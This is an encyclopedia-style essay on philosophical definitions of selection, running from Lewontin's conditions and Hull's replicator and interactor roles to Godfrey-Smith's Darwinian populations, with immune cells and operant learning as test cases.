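# General accounts of selection: genes, antibodies, learned behavior and neural network training

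## Why anyone wants a general definition of selection

In biology, selection is a process in which a population changes because some members survive and reproduce more than others. Biologists get this sense of the word from Charles Darwin, who used the idea to explain how species come to fit their surroundings. In the twentieth century, researchers in other fields adopted the word. Immunologists say that an infection selects certain cells from the body's stock, and behavior analysts, who study how consequences change what an animal does, say that rewards select some actions over others. The word has since appeared in discussions of how engineers train artificial neural networks. A general account of selection is an attempt to state what, if anything, these processes have in common besides the word.

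One reason to want a general definition of selection is that philosophers use selection to explain functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only pumping is its function. On the prevailing analysis, which Justine Kingsbury sets out in *Learning and Selection* (2008), this is because efficient pumping helped our ancestors out-reproduce their rivals. The philosopher David Papineau wanted to extend this analysis to beliefs. Beliefs about protons did not help our ancestors survive, but if learning is itself a selection process, a learned belief might still have a function as a heart does. Kingsbury concluded that the extension fails, but judging whether it does requires first deciding what counts as selection.

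Scientists have a more practical reason to want a general definition, since it can help them form hypotheses. Darden and Cain (1989), in *Selection Type Theories*, imagined a researcher who must explain how one thing comes to fit another, such as how an immune system comes to match an antigen, the foreign substance it reacts against. Selection theories have solved such problems before. The researcher could take an abstract outline of a selection theory and fill in the details of the new case to get hypotheses to test.

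### Lewontin's recipe

Most discussions start from three conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin set down in 1970. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, thought them perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the subject. As Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, has it, a population evolves by natural selection while the following hold:

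1. Individuals differ in form, physiology or behavior (variation).
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness).
3. Parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who also contribute more (heredity).

Suppose a flask of rich broth holds 100 cells of each of two bacterial strains. Cells of the first strain divide every 20 minutes and cells of the second every 30, and daughter cells divide at the same rate as their parent. After one hour there are 800 cells of the first strain and 400 of the second. After three hours there are 51,200 and 6,400, so the faster strain has grown from half of the population to about 89 percent without any cell starving. Lewontin used the example of bacteria in surplus broth to argue that natural selection does not require competition for a scarce resource, although Darwin reached his theory by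 thinking about overpopulation.

If division times were random rather than inherited, some cells would still leave more descendants than others, but the descendants of fast cells would be no faster than the rest, so the mix would not shift from one generation to the next. Something similar happens in nature when organisms with two different versions of a gene do better than organisms with two copies of the same version. The population can reach a balance at which selection continues but the mix of versions stays the same, because a parent's fitness no longer predicts its offspring's. If the two versions are equally common and mating is random, half of any parent's offspring will have the favored mixed pair, whichever pair the parent had.

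Lewontin's conditions do not specify the mechanism of inheritance, which might be genetic or cultural, and do not require that the individuals be organisms. Among his examples was an experiment in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put strands of RNA in a test tube with an enzyme that copies them. Nothing in the tube was alive, but copying errors produced mutants, including one that resisted a chemical that inhibits RNA synthesis. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled in number in 2.0 minutes and the original type in 4.1; without it, both took 1.0 minute. People speak of a recipe because a population can meet the conditions whatever its members are made of. The chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* treats Lewontin's summary as a conditional statement, whereas Darwin's generalizes about actual species.

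### Change among individuals and change within them

The population of bacteria in the flask became faster because the proportions shifted, although no individual bacterium changed its pace. Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, called this kind of change "variational" and contrasted it with "transformational" change, in which a collection changes because every member changes in the same way. Their modern example is the population of stars, which evolves because each star passes through the same life history, from the main sequence to red giant to white dwarf. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory of evolution was also transformational. It held that giraffes as a species acquired long necks because each giraffe stretched its own.

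In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates the contrast with a schoolroom in which all the pupils read at the same grade level. The school may have admitted only children who could already read that well, or it may have admitted anyone and had a teacher bring each child up to the standard. The room looks the same in both cases, so we need its history to know which explanation is right. Teaching would explain both why the room contains only good readers and why each child in it can read. An admissions test would explain only the first, because a test doesn't teach anyone to read.

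Levins and Lewontin also claimed that, as far as anyone knew, the evolution of living organisms is the only historical process with the variational form. If that were right, a general account of selection would apply to very little else. The claim is surprising coming from Lewontin, because his 1970 paper had already described selection among molecules in a test tube and among cells in a single body.

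### Replicators and interactors

The 1970 paper also contributed to a long dispute over the "units of selection". When swift deer escape predators and leave more fawns, the thing selected could be the deer, the herd, or the genes that make deer swift. Richard Dawkins argued that it was the genes. He called anything that gets copied a replicator, and the bodies that house replicators vehicles. An individual deer is a vehicle. It dies, and its offspring are not copies of it, but its genes may be copied indefinitely. Dawkins held that evolution by natural selection cannot occur without replicators, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* notes, other accounts require only reproduction. His critics objected that predators catch whole deer and do not act directly on genes. They also objected that the same gene can help or harm depending on the genes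 it is paired with. For example, one copy of the human sickle-cell gene protects people against malaria, but two copies often kill them.

In 1980 the philosopher David Hull argued that Dawkins had used the word "replicator" for two roles. Genes make copies of themselves, and they also affect how many copies get made, through the bodies they help to build. Hull kept "replicator" for the first role and defined it as "an entity that passes on its structure directly in replication". He called an entity in the second role an interactor. It interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that causes some replicators to leave more copies than others. The result is usually the evolution of a lineage, a sequence of entities each descended from an earlier one.

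Separating the two roles removes much of the dispute over the deer. The gene is the replicator and the deer is the interactor, so someone who calls the gene the unit of selection need not be contradicting someone who names the deer. A case that Lewontin had described in house mice shows the benefit more clearly. Certain mutant genes get into more than their share of the successful sperm, but a mouse with two copies of such a gene dies or is sterile. Where the effect is sterility, a small population dies out if every mouse in it has two copies. Lewontin counted three levels of selection operating at once, with selection among sperm favoring the gene and selection among mice and among populations working against it. Asking for *the* unit of selection here leads to an argument, whereas in Hull's terms there is one replicator, the gene, and there are interactors at three levels.

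This eased the dispute but did not end it. Robert Brandon proposed using "levels of selection" for the question about interactors and "units" for the question about replicators. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, Elisabeth Lloyd adds two questions that people had confused with these: which entities benefit from selection in the long run, and which end up with adaptations. Biologists also kept disagreeing about how often whole groups are interactors, partly because of the mathematics they used. Michael Wade pointed out in 1978 that in the standard models, all migrants mixed in a common pool before founding new groups, which evens out the differences between groups that group selection depends on. Hull's requirement of a cohesive whole is also disputed. Prieto, in a recent manuscript, *Individuality and Selection Redux*, challenges the assumption that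 a unit of selection must be an individual.

### Antibodies, habits and an abstract schema

Replicator and interactor are roles, so in principle things other than genes and organisms could fill them. By 1980 immunologists had been working with a selection theory for over twenty years. Niels Jerne had suggested that the body holds thousands of different antibody molecules before it meets an antigen, and that the antigen triggers production of more of the antibody that matches it. In 1957 Macfarlane Burnet, arguing by analogy from Darwin, applied this idea to cells instead of molecules. In his theory, each cell makes one kind of antibody, and an antigen stimulates the cells whose antibody fits it to multiply. Lewontin estimated in 1970 that the theory needed around 10,000 cell types.

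Cells that make the right antibody exist before the infection, and the antigen causes them to multiply rather than causing other cells to start making that antibody. This is the same kind of change as in Sober's admissions test example, and it counts against the claim that only species change variationally. The animal also changes, since it can now fight off a disease that it could not fight off before. Selection among the cells is therefore also a transformation of the animal, and asking whether a process is variational or transformational makes sense only once the population is specified.

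The psychologist Donald Campbell argued, in papers from 1960 onward, that gains in knowledge of every sort, from perception to science, rest on what he called blind variation and selective retention. This requires a mechanism that produces variants without advance information about which will succeed, a consistent standard for eliminating some of them, and a mechanism for preserving the rest. Most writers on cultural change had treated genes as the model and argued from them by analogy. In *A Mechanism and Its Metaphysics*, Hull (1988) prefers to begin with an analysis that applies equally to every selection process, including the selection of genes, and cites Campbell as a forerunner of this approach.

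B. F. Skinner, a psychologist known for studying reward and punishment, made a comparable claim about behavior. A hungry pigeon in a box scratches the floor, wanders about and occasionally pecks a button that releases food. Over time it pecks the button more and does the other things less. Skinner called this operant conditioning. In *Selection by consequences* (Skinner 1984, first published in 1981), he ranked it as a second kind of selection, between natural selection and the evolution of cultures. He held that selection by consequences occurs only in living things and in machines made by living things. His comparison with natural selection is harder to work out in detail than Burnet's, because immune cells descend from one another by division, while it is not obvious in what sense today's peck descends from yesterday's.

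Darden and Cain tried to write down what theories of selection share. They drew their schema from natural selection and then applied it to antibodies and to theories that the brain develops by selection among groups of neurons. The schema begins with a set of individuals that vary, in an environment with certain critical factors, as when pale and dark moths live among soot-blackened trees. Because the individuals vary, they interact with that environment differently, and some benefit while others suffer. Those that benefit may then reproduce more, and over many generations the benefits may accumulate in a lineage.

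Darden and Cain's main addition to Lewontin is the interaction. His conditions include different rates of reproduction among variants but not the reason for the difference, and if all we can say of the fittest is that they survived, "survival of the fittest" is empty. Variants can also become more or less common by luck. The paleontologists Elisabeth Vrba and Stephen Jay Gould called any such shift in proportions "sorting" and used "selection" only for one of its causes. Darden and Cain were much less strict than Campbell about the origin of the variants. They allowed a selection theory to leave out how variety arose, as long as it is there beforehand.

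### Too broad or too narrow

They treat reproduction as something that may follow, which raises a problem. Kingsbury describes rocks on a beach that differ in hardness. The waves grind the soft ones to sand first, so after a time mostly hard rocks remain. The rocks vary, and their interaction with the environment explains why some outlast others. But they have no descendants, and nobody would say that their hardness is *for* resisting the sea. Kingsbury therefore counts the beach as a case of one-shot sorting and reserves "selection" for processes that go through repeated rounds of copying. Someone who distinguishes selection from its evolutionary results could reasonably disagree. The rocks are similar enough to the moths that whether they count as a case of selection can depend on a single clause of the definition.

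A definition of selection that is too loose includes processes that are not selection. If selection occurred whenever the surroundings determine which of several possible states will last, a ball rolling down a slope would count, because it could be at many points but comes to rest only at the bottom. Hull saw this problem and required any general analysis to cover biological evolution, the immune response and cultural learning but not lead balls rolling down inclined planes or planets circling the sun. It is just as easy to make the definition too narrow. If it mentions DNA, or assumes the kind of parenthood that organisms have, it may exclude antibodies and habits before anyone has looked at how they work, and the general account then covers only the case it started from.

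Philosophers are still working out how broad a definition of selection should be. Papale and Doolittle (2024), in *Towards a More General Theory of Evolution by Natural Selection*, start from Hull's framework and try to extend it to more cases. In 2001, Hull, the immunologist Rodney Langman and the behavior analyst Sigrid Glenn proposed a definition meant to cover genes, antibodies and learned behavior alike. They defined selection as repeated cycles of copying, variation and interaction with an environment, in which the interaction causes some things to be copied more than others. Godfrey-Smith argued that populations are Darwinian to different degrees, with no single cutoff.

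## Darwinian populations and degrees of selection

Under the definition that Hull, Langman and Glenn proposed, a process either is selection or is not. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) set loose minimum requirements for natural selection, which a great many collections of things meet. He then asked what more a population needs before selection can build something as complicated as an eye, and answered with a list of properties that come in degrees. If he is right, we often learn more by asking how closely, and in which respects, a process resembles the clearest cases of selection than by asking whether it is selection.

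The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Kim Sterelny and the biologist David Queller reviewed the book at length. Their reviews appeared with Godfrey-Smith's replies as Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*.

### The minimal concept

Godfrey-Smith uses "Darwinian population" for any collection of things that can change by natural selection, and he calls its members Darwinian individuals. The minimal requirements are close to Lewontin's three: variation, heredity and differences in reproduction. Hull's framework has two roles, replicator and interactor, but Godfrey-Smith's has only one, and he applies the same test to a gene, a cell, a deer or a herd. The term is still in use, and Bourrat (2024), in *Individuality Through Ecology*, credits him with it and lists discreteness, reproduction and heredity as the marks of a Darwinian individual.

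A population can meet Lewontin's conditions and still not change. *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter of Godfrey-Smith's textbook *Philosophy of Biology* (2013), gives an example adapted from Brandon. Two large and two small individuals reproduce asexually. The large ones have three offspring between them, two large and one small, and the small ones have one small offspring between them. Size varies, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and large individuals reproduce more. Yet the new generation again has two large members and two small ones, because the large parents' tendency to have smaller offspring exactly offsets their higher number of offspring.

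A summary that counts offspring per parent also misses differences in timing. In Lewontin's flask of broth, each bacterium of either strain leaves two daughters, and the faster strain gains only because its cells divide sooner. As Sterelny explains, Godfrey-Smith concluded that no simple list of necessary and sufficient conditions is literally true of every case. He suggested instead reading Lewontin's summary as a model that describes a simple system many real populations resemble.

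Some populations, such as the cells of a worker ant (Sterelny's example), meet the minimal requirements but have very limited potential for change. The ant's cells divide, daughter cells resemble their mother cell, and some mutations affect how well a cell reproduces. Godfrey-Smith calls populations that can evolve complex new features paradigm cases, and those that only approach the minimal requirements marginal cases. A population can move from one grade to another. Wolf packs, for example, might start as a marginal case and become a clear one if, over many generations, packs grew more integrated and daughter packs came to resemble the packs they split from.

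### Five properties that come in degrees

Godfrey-Smith imagines scoring a population from 0 to 1 on each of five properties and treating the scores as coordinates in a space, with paradigm cases near the corner where all five are high. He admits that the properties are hard to measure. Queller still defends the exercise, saying its purpose is to help people think about selection.

Fidelity of heredity (H) is how closely offspring resemble their parents. Suppose an organ depends on twenty small improvements, and each passes from parent to offspring with probability 0.9. About 12 percent of offspring would get all twenty. If the probability were 0.999, about 98 percent would. When fidelity is low, a population loses adaptations faster than selection can accumulate them. Fidelity can also be too high, since perfect copying would introduce no new variants.

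Selection can act only where there are differences, and the abundance of variation (V) measures how many there are. Queller applies V to genes. If every member of a species has the same DNA sequence at a given site, V is zero there, but a single mutation makes selection possible at once.

The letter α stands for competition, or how far one individual's reproductive success reduces that of others. Lewontin used his flask to argue that selection doesn't require competition. Godfrey-Smith can agree, since competition is not among the minimal requirements, and still hold that the clearest cases have it. With strong competition, an unusually fit newcomer affects the prospects of everyone in the population. Competition also helps determine which individuals belong to a population. Sterelny's example is the possums on Black Mountain in Canberra, which seldom meet those on Mount Ainslie because part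 of the city lies between them. A possum's success on one hill barely reduces that of possums on the other, so by this test they are closer to two populations than to one. Sterelny thinks α is only a first attempt at the problem. A tree in a large forest competes with its neighbors, and they compete with theirs, but trees a kilometer apart hardly affect each other, and a single score for competition cannot represent such a chain.

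The fourth property, C, is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, a picture biologists often use in which each possible form of an organism is a location and its fitness is the height of the ground. On a smooth landscape, organisms that differ slightly in form differ slightly in fitness, so a population can climb by small steps. On a rugged one, the population gets stuck on a low hill because every small step away leads down. Dan-Erik Nilsson and Susanne Pelger's model of how eyes evolved assumes a smooth landscape, in which each small gain in sharpness of vision brings a small gain in fitness.

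The last property, S, is the degree to which differences in reproduction depend on individuals' intrinsic features, meaning those that do not depend on the existence or arrangement of other things. S is low if lightning kills one of two nearly identical animals and the other raises a large family. Location, another of Godfrey-Smith's examples, is extrinsic, but offspring inherit it in a sense because many animals breed close to where they were born. Since a good location can bring more offspring, a population of possums could shift toward the better parts of a forest by something like natural selection. But if location were most of what mattered, the population could only move around, and the possums themselves would stay much the same.

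### Three kinds of reproduction

All of this assumes that we can tell who is whose parent, which is often hard. Hundreds of aspen trees may grow from one root system, and a strawberry plant sends out runners that take root and become new plants. Some botanists regard this as growth rather than reproduction, because the new plants have nearly the same genes as the old one. The biologist Daniel Janzen even argued that all the dandelions grown from one plant's asexual seeds are parts of a single scattered individual, like a tree without a trunk. Godfrey-Smith replies that if reproduction required new genes, a bacterium that divided without mutating would not have reproduced, yet bacteria plainly evolve. By his own permissive standard, selection can act on strawberry plants if they vary, differ in how many runners they produce, and pass their distinctive traits on to the plants that grow from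 those runners, whether we call this growth or reproduction.

In *Individuals*, another chapter of the textbook, Godfrey-Smith divides reproducers into three kinds. A bacterium is a simple reproducer. It needs food and suitable surroundings, but it contains its own machinery for making another bacterium. Genes and viruses are scaffolded reproducers, because they depend on machinery outside themselves. A virus, for example, has to enter a cell and use the cell's machinery to make new viruses. Collective reproducers, such as humans, are made of parts that can themselves reproduce.

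With collectives, it can be unclear whether the whole has reproduced or only its parts. When a herd of buffalo grows and splits in two, we could say that the herd has had an offspring or only that there are more buffalo. Godfrey-Smith scores such cases as 0, ½ or 1 on each of three features. The first is a bottleneck, a narrow stage in the life cycle, ideally a single cell. Because the whole body grows from that stage, a mutation there can affect all of it. The second is a germ line, or some other division between parts that reproduce the whole and parts that do not, as between a queen bee and her workers. The third is integration, which covers the general division of labor and how much the parts depend on one another.

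Humans score high on all three. An oak has a one-celled bottleneck but much less division between reproductive and other cells, since each branch can produce its own pollen and acorns. An aspen spreading by its roots also lacks the one-celled bottleneck. Slime molds have no such bottleneck because they form when thousands of separate amoebae crawl together, but they have some reproductive division, since only some of the cells become spores. A buffalo herd scores low on all three.

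Two limits on the idea of reproduction matter outside biology. The first concerns multiplication. A caterpillar that becomes a butterfly loses many of its cells and in a way makes a fresh start, but one caterpillar can yield only one butterfly. Godfrey-Smith points out that if nothing multiplies, members of a population can differ in fitness only if the population keeps shrinking. The second limit concerns prions, the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease. A prion causes another protein to take on its abnormal shape. Godfrey-Smith calls this a very dubious case of reproduction, because the second protein already existed and the prion only reshaped it.

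### How selection can produce something new

The geneticist Hugo de Vries objected that natural selection is only a sieve. It can keep some variants and discard others, but mutation has to produce them first, so selection seems unable to explain where anything new comes from. *Evolution and Natural Selection* responds by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. A distribution explanation starts from a given set of variants and shows why some are common and others rare. An origin explanation shows why a population came to contain a certain kind of individual. Godfrey-Smith argues that selection contributes to both.

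Suppose an animal with genetic background X needs just one more mutation to have a working eye, and this mutation occurs once in a million births. If ten animals are born with X in each generation, we should expect to wait about 100,000 generations for the eye. If selection has spread X, for whatever use it already has, to a million births per generation, we should expect the mutation about once per generation. Selection makes the eye more likely by increasing the number of animals with X, not merely their share of the population. This gives the mutation more chances to occur, though selection does not cause it. The eye then becomes part of the background for the next mutation. Godfrey-Smith thinks "sieve" is a poor metaphor for selection because selection amplifies variants as well as filtering them.

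This explains why a population that scores badly on the five properties usually achieves little. If fidelity is low, X breaks down before the next step arrives. If the landscape is rugged, X may be harmful by itself and never spread. If reproductive success depends mostly on location, X has no particular tendency to spread. Competition matters less directly. When rabbits multiplied in Australia, fit and less fit rabbits increased together for a while. Once resources are scarce, however, one type can grow in numbers only if another declines.

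The steps must also repeat. The ancient philosopher Empedocles imagined an early period in which all sorts of creatures appeared and the monsters among them died out. His account included only one round of variation and selection, so the survivors never served as the starting point for further variation.

### Body cells, B cells and trial and error

The cells in a human body still vary, divide and pass on their traits, so they are still Darwinian individuals. But Godfrey-Smith calls them partly "de-Darwinized", because they lost much of what makes a population evolve when single-celled ancestors evolved into animals. Each of us starts as one cell, so our cells begin with almost no variation, though they diverge later. Godfrey-Smith estimates about 1.8 new single-letter mutations per cell division, so two cells whose lineages separated forty divisions ago would differ in roughly 144 places,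 mostly in DNA that does not code for proteins. Few of these differences have lasting effects, because only cells in the germ line can contribute to a child. A cell gets into the germ line largely by being in the right part of the embryo, which makes S low. Competition among body cells is also weak, except in cancer.

Godfrey-Smith mentions the immune system as a case where mutation among body cells is useful. In *Evolution and Natural Selection* he describes Burnet's theory and says that its basic insight has held up. He says "the analogy is becoming weaker" with the developing brain, which starts with too many connections and trims the useless ones. The analogy is weaker still for trial-and-error learning. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes processes in which successful variants are retained because they reproduce from those in which a central mechanism retains them. Learning is of the second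 type, because "a successful behavior does not make more behaviors". The brain registers that an action went well and later produces similar actions. He also thinks that Skinner overstated how much of learning is trial and error.

The order is therefore immune cells, brain wiring, then learned behavior. Godfrey-Smith scores none of them in that chapter. The table applies his properties to two cases he describes only in words, so the placements are not his. The first is a population of B cells (the immune cells that make antibodies) during affinity maturation, when they repeatedly divide, mutate and are selected for tighter binding. The second is a rat's presses on a lever that delivers food.

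| Property | B cells in affinity maturation | Rewarded lever presses |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of heredity (H) | High: daughters inherit the mother's antibody genes, with occasional mutations | Unclear: later presses resemble earlier ones, but only through changes in the brain |
| Abundance of variation (V) | High: the antibody genes mutate unusually fast | Moderate: presses differ in force, duration and paw used |
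| Competition (α) | High: cells compete for antigen and for survival signals | Moderate: time spent pressing one way is not available for other actions |
| Smoothness (C) | Moderate to high: many mutations change binding slightly, but some ruin the antibody | Depends on the reward rule: low with an all-or-nothing threshold, higher if a trainer rewards gradual approximations |
| Intrinsic character (S) | High: success depends largely on the antibody's shape | Depends on the reward rule: high if food requires a certain force, low if every tenth press earns food |
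| Kind of reproduction | Simple | Scaffolded at most, with no definite parent |
| Grade | Near paradigm, within narrow limits | Marginal |

B cells score much better than other body cells because the body lets them mutate rapidly and compete, which it mostly suppresses in other cells. But selection acts on little besides the antibody, and the improvements disappear when the animal dies because B cells are not part of the germ line. The five properties do not include how long a process can continue, so a population can score well on all of them and still have only a few weeks to evolve.

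For lever presses, the last property in the table, S, depends on how the experimenter sets up the rewards. If every tenth press earns food, the tenth press may be exactly like the ninth, and it succeeds only because of its place in the sequence, just as the possum does well because of where it lives. If only hard presses earn food, success depends on the press itself. The same rat with the same lever is therefore a better case of selection under the second rule than under the first.

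The main difficulty is identifying a press's parents. Godfrey-Smith's starting definition of reproduction requires that particular earlier individuals be mainly responsible for the new one. Hundreds of earlier presses may have shaped today's press by changing the rat's brain, and it is hard to call any one of them its parent. Someone who sees learning as selection could borrow a reply from Dennett, who defends the idea that bits of culture reproduce. A child may need to hear a word several times before saying it, and Dennett counts all of those utterances together as the parents of the child's own. Rewarded presses might be joint parents in the same way. But the reward also looks like the prion, because it changes something that already exists, in this case the rat's tendency to press. "Marginal" therefore seems a fair grade, though one could reasonably deny that presses reproduce at all.

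### Dennett on marginal cases, agents and information

Dennett praised the book for showing how to think about marginal cases "without marginalizing them". He said that they are as real, and as important for understanding biology, as the clear ones. He compared them to therapsids, the animals between reptiles and mammals, which were just as real as their ancestors and descendants.

Dennett thought that Godfrey-Smith should have taken his own idea further. Before anything on Earth could copy itself reliably, some chemical networks probably lasted longer or grew faster than others. Dennett argued that persistence can partly substitute for reproduction, since whatever persists can be modified again. Godfrey-Smith had called persistence a weaker link than reproduction, and Dennett complained that he gave no reason for this. One possible reason is that persistence alone does not create more places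 for the next useful change to occur. The hard rocks on Kingsbury's beach, for example, last but never become more numerous. Dennett's chemical networks could also grow, which would create more such places.

Their direct exchange was about two other matters. One was whether to describe evolution as a contest among agents with goals. Dennett holds that biologists should always ask who benefits. Queller agrees that such talk is useful, because it gives quick answers. For example, selection would not favor a gene that gives a full sibling one extra offspring but leaves a half sibling with three fewer, because if full siblings count at one half and half siblings at one quarter, the gene gains 0.5 and loses 0.75. Godfrey-Smith accepts that no argument of principle can refute a rule of thumb that works, but he objects to the theory that selection always needs an underlying selfish beneficiary.

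He shows this with a model by Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli. Two different genes, A and B, each cause an organism to help its neighbors, and any organism with both genes dies. Carriers of A always meet carriers of B, while organisms with neither gene meet only each other. If helping takes one unit from the helper and gives the partner three, each helper gains two units overall and the non-helpers gain nothing, so both genes spread. Yet carriers of A never help each other. Someone looking for a gene that spreads because its carriers help each other would not find one and would wrongly expect helping to die out.

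Dennett and Godfrey-Smith also disagreed about whether inheritance is the transmission of information. Dennett imagined a couple who have their genomes sequenced. A computer mixes the two sequences as sex would, a laboratory builds DNA to match the result, and the DNA goes into an egg that becomes a child. Godfrey-Smith agreed that the child is the couple's offspring. Dennett concluded that ordinary reproduction must also be a matter of information, since only information passed from the parents to the laboratory. Godfrey-Smith replied that using a computer for a task does not show that the task is about information. He thought reproduction depends on structure in the parents leading to similar structure in the child. He regarded a gene as a strand of DNA and its copy as a second, similar strand, whereas Dennett held that both strands carry the same abstract gene.

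### What makes a case a paradigm

Researchers also disagree about which properties belong on the list. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends competition as a core feature of the clearest cases but argues that exchangeability is also needed. This idea, from the biologist Alan Templeton, is roughly that members of a population can take one another's place.

Godfrey-Smith regards most genes as marginal Darwinian individuals at best, partly because they are hard to count and partly because they are scaffolded reproducers, which rely on outside machinery to reproduce. Queller accepts the list of five properties but thinks genes do very well on all of them and copy more faithfully than organisms do. He also thinks that relying on outside machinery should not count against genes. Cowbirds leave other birds to raise their young, and males rely on the cellular machinery in the female's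 egg, but nobody doubts that both are Darwinian individuals. If Queller is right, the need for outside machinery is not enough to exclude lever presses either, and the objection to them has to rest on their lack of definite parents.

Sterelny objects to treating intrinsic character as a separate factor. Living behind a good dam is not an intrinsic feature of a beaver, but beavers behind deep, well-built dams do better than those behind poor ones, and dam building surely evolved through the gradual accumulation of improvements. Sterelny suggests that the relevant question is whether the cause of the resemblance between parents and offspring lies within them. Possums that happen to be born in a good area owe their advantage to outside causes, whereas beavers build and maintain their surroundings. He also asks whether a rat's food preferences are intrinsic, given that they depend on its mother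 and its early experience. Godfrey-Smith answers that they are, since a trait can have outside causes and still be a feature of the rat alone.

Sterelny's hardest case for the framework is the partnership between ants and acacia trees. Some acacias grow hollow structures in which ants live, and the ants guard the tree. The partnership looks like a well-adapted unit, but the trees and ants reproduce separately, and a young tree usually gets its ants from somewhere else. If the partnership is a Darwinian individual, it is therefore a marginal one, yet it is complex and new. Sterelny concluded that selection is not always weak in marginal cases, and that the older framework of replicators and vehicles handles this one better.

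Godfrey-Smith responded by distinguishing two kinds of origin explanation. In a direct explanation, a single population changes until a new kind of individual appears in it. In a co-evolutionary explanation, two populations change separately, each as part of the other's environment, and a new combination results. Ants and acacias are each ordinary Darwinian populations, so selection explains their partnership without having acted on a population of partnerships. If the ants began to seek out and colonize their own tree's seedlings, the pair might eventually reproduce together, as the ancestors of our cells and their mitochondria did. Until then, he argues, the partnership is not a unit of selection, because it does not reproduce.

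## Does selection require copying?

*A General Account of Selection*, by Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001), includes replication, or copying, in its definition of selection. On this definition, selection among people depends on their genes, because children are not copies of their parents. Godfrey-Smith holds that selection requires only reproduction. Other philosophers think that even this is too strict, and that outlasting one's rivals can be enough.

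A definition of selection that requires copying still covers the immune system, because B cells copy their antibody genes whenever they divide. It may not cover operant behavior, which is behavior that changes with its consequences. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever will press it more, but it is not clear what, if anything, the rat has copied.

### Why copying seems necessary

Hull and his co-authors put great weight on repetition, and one can build an argument for copying from it:

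1. Selection builds adaptations by adding one improvement to another over many rounds.
2. A round can add to an earlier improvement only if that improvement is still present.
3. An improvement stays present only if whatever has it passes it on to something new.
4. Passing a feature on to something new means copying it.
5. So selection can build adaptations only where there is copying.

Godfrey-Smith rejects the claim that passing a feature on means copying it. Those who think persistence is enough deny that features must be passed on at all, since an improvement also remains if the thing that has it lasts.

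Even if every premise were true, the conclusion would be about building adaptations, while the definition is about selection itself. Applying the conclusion to the definition would require another premise, that a process unable to build adaptations should not be called "selection". Godfrey-Smith's distinction between minimal and paradigm cases gives him a reason not to add this premise, since a population could undergo selection without ever producing anything like an eye.

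### Resemblance without replicators

In a 2001 commentary on the article by Hull, Langman and Glenn, Godfrey-Smith argued that selection needs only a correlation between parents and offspring. Suppose, for example, that adults in a population average 170 centimeters in height, that those who become parents average 174, and that children on average keep half of their parents' advantage. If nothing else changes, the next generation will average 172. To calculate this, we need to know how strongly children resemble their parents, but not why.

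Selection can work without copying if offspring still resemble their parents. Children do resemble their parents because they have copies of their parents' genes, but resemblance could also arise without replicators. Many nineteenth-century naturalists thought that inheritance blends the parents' traits, so that a child's height would fall midway between its mother's and its father's, and no separate factor would pass intact from one generation to the next. Under blending, tall parents would still have taller children than short parents, so selection for height would still work.

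But selection would not work for long under blending inheritance. If mating is random and every child's height is exactly the average of its parents' heights, the variance in height halves with each generation. After ten generations, less than a thousandth of it would remain, and selection would have almost nothing to act on unless large new differences kept appearing. Blending therefore supports Godfrey-Smith's view that the definition of selection should not require replicators, since selection can occur without them. It also gives Hull and his co-authors a good reason to care about copying, because replicators preserve the variation that selection uses.

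Hull, Langman and Glenn explained replication partly in terms of information, and Godfrey-Smith objected to this too. He thought that information and replication occur in only some selection processes, and that neither belongs in an abstract description of selection meant to help researchers find it in new fields. In their response, Hull and his co-authors acknowledged that the commentators had mostly accepted variation and environmental interaction but had criticized the account of replication, especially its reliance on information.

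### Siblings or descendants?

The philosopher Todd Grantham questioned whether operant responses descend from one another, comparing them to the successive offspring of one mother. A rat's lever presses likewise all come from one lasting structure, which experience modifies between presses. If Grantham is right, the presses do not form a lineage, because in a lineage each member arises from an earlier one.

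Earlier presses can affect later ones without being their parents, just as an older sibling can affect a younger one. If a woman with Rh-negative blood carries an Rh-positive child, her immune system may begin to make antibodies that can harm a later Rh-positive child. The first child affects the second by changing their mother.

A better defense of Hull's account is that the change in the mother does not make the second child resemble the first. A rat that gets food for a hard press becomes more likely to press hard again, so later presses owe some of their resemblance to the earlier one. This is closer to inheritance than Grantham's comparison suggests. But the rat could already press hard before it got the food, so the earlier press need not have supplied any of the later one's structure, whereas a parent's DNA supplies some of a child's.

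Another commentator, José Burgos, proposed treating neurons as the interactors and the strengths of the connections between them as the replicators.

The behavior analyst William Baum suggested replacing replication with "recurrence". An activity such as pressing a lever occurs, stops and occurs again, and its consequences affect how much the animal does it later. This suits behavior analysts because they can measure how often an activity recurs without claiming that anything inside the animal makes copies.

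Recurrence alone is much too broad a criterion, however. The geyser Old Faithful erupts repeatedly, its eruptions vary in length, and a long one usually delays the next, but no type of eruption becomes more common because of its effects. To exclude the geyser, Baum would have to add that some forms of an activity recur more because of their consequences. But this is nearly the definition of operant behavior. Operant learning would then be selection almost by definition, and comparing it with evolution would be less informative about learning than it seemed.

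### One press at a time

A herd contains fast and slow deer at the same time, whereas a rat's lever presses happen one after another. Hull, Langman and Glenn treated a sequence with no simultaneous alternatives as a limiting case of selection. A circle is similarly a limiting case of an ellipse, reached when the two focal points move together until they meet. One can likewise imagine a population shrinking until only one member exists at any time.

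When only one member exists at a time, it has no rivals to out-reproduce, so we have to compare periods of time instead. If 20 of a rat's first 100 presses were hard and 60 of its latest 100 were, the share of hard presses has tripled, which looks like what happened to the faster bacteria in Lewontin's flask.

But a die could produce the same kind of record. If someone files the die a little between throws, sixes may become more common, though no six descends from an earlier six. The proportions shift because a single object has changed, which Levins and Lewontin called transformational change. We cannot tell from a record of presses alone whether the rat is like the flask or the die. We also need to know whether alternatives exist side by side inside the animal, and whether some multiply at the expense of others.

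The limiting-case reply therefore allows sequences to count as selection, but it doesn't show that learning involves copying. Hull and his co-authors reported that their commentators thought the account might fit genes and the immune system but not operant learning.

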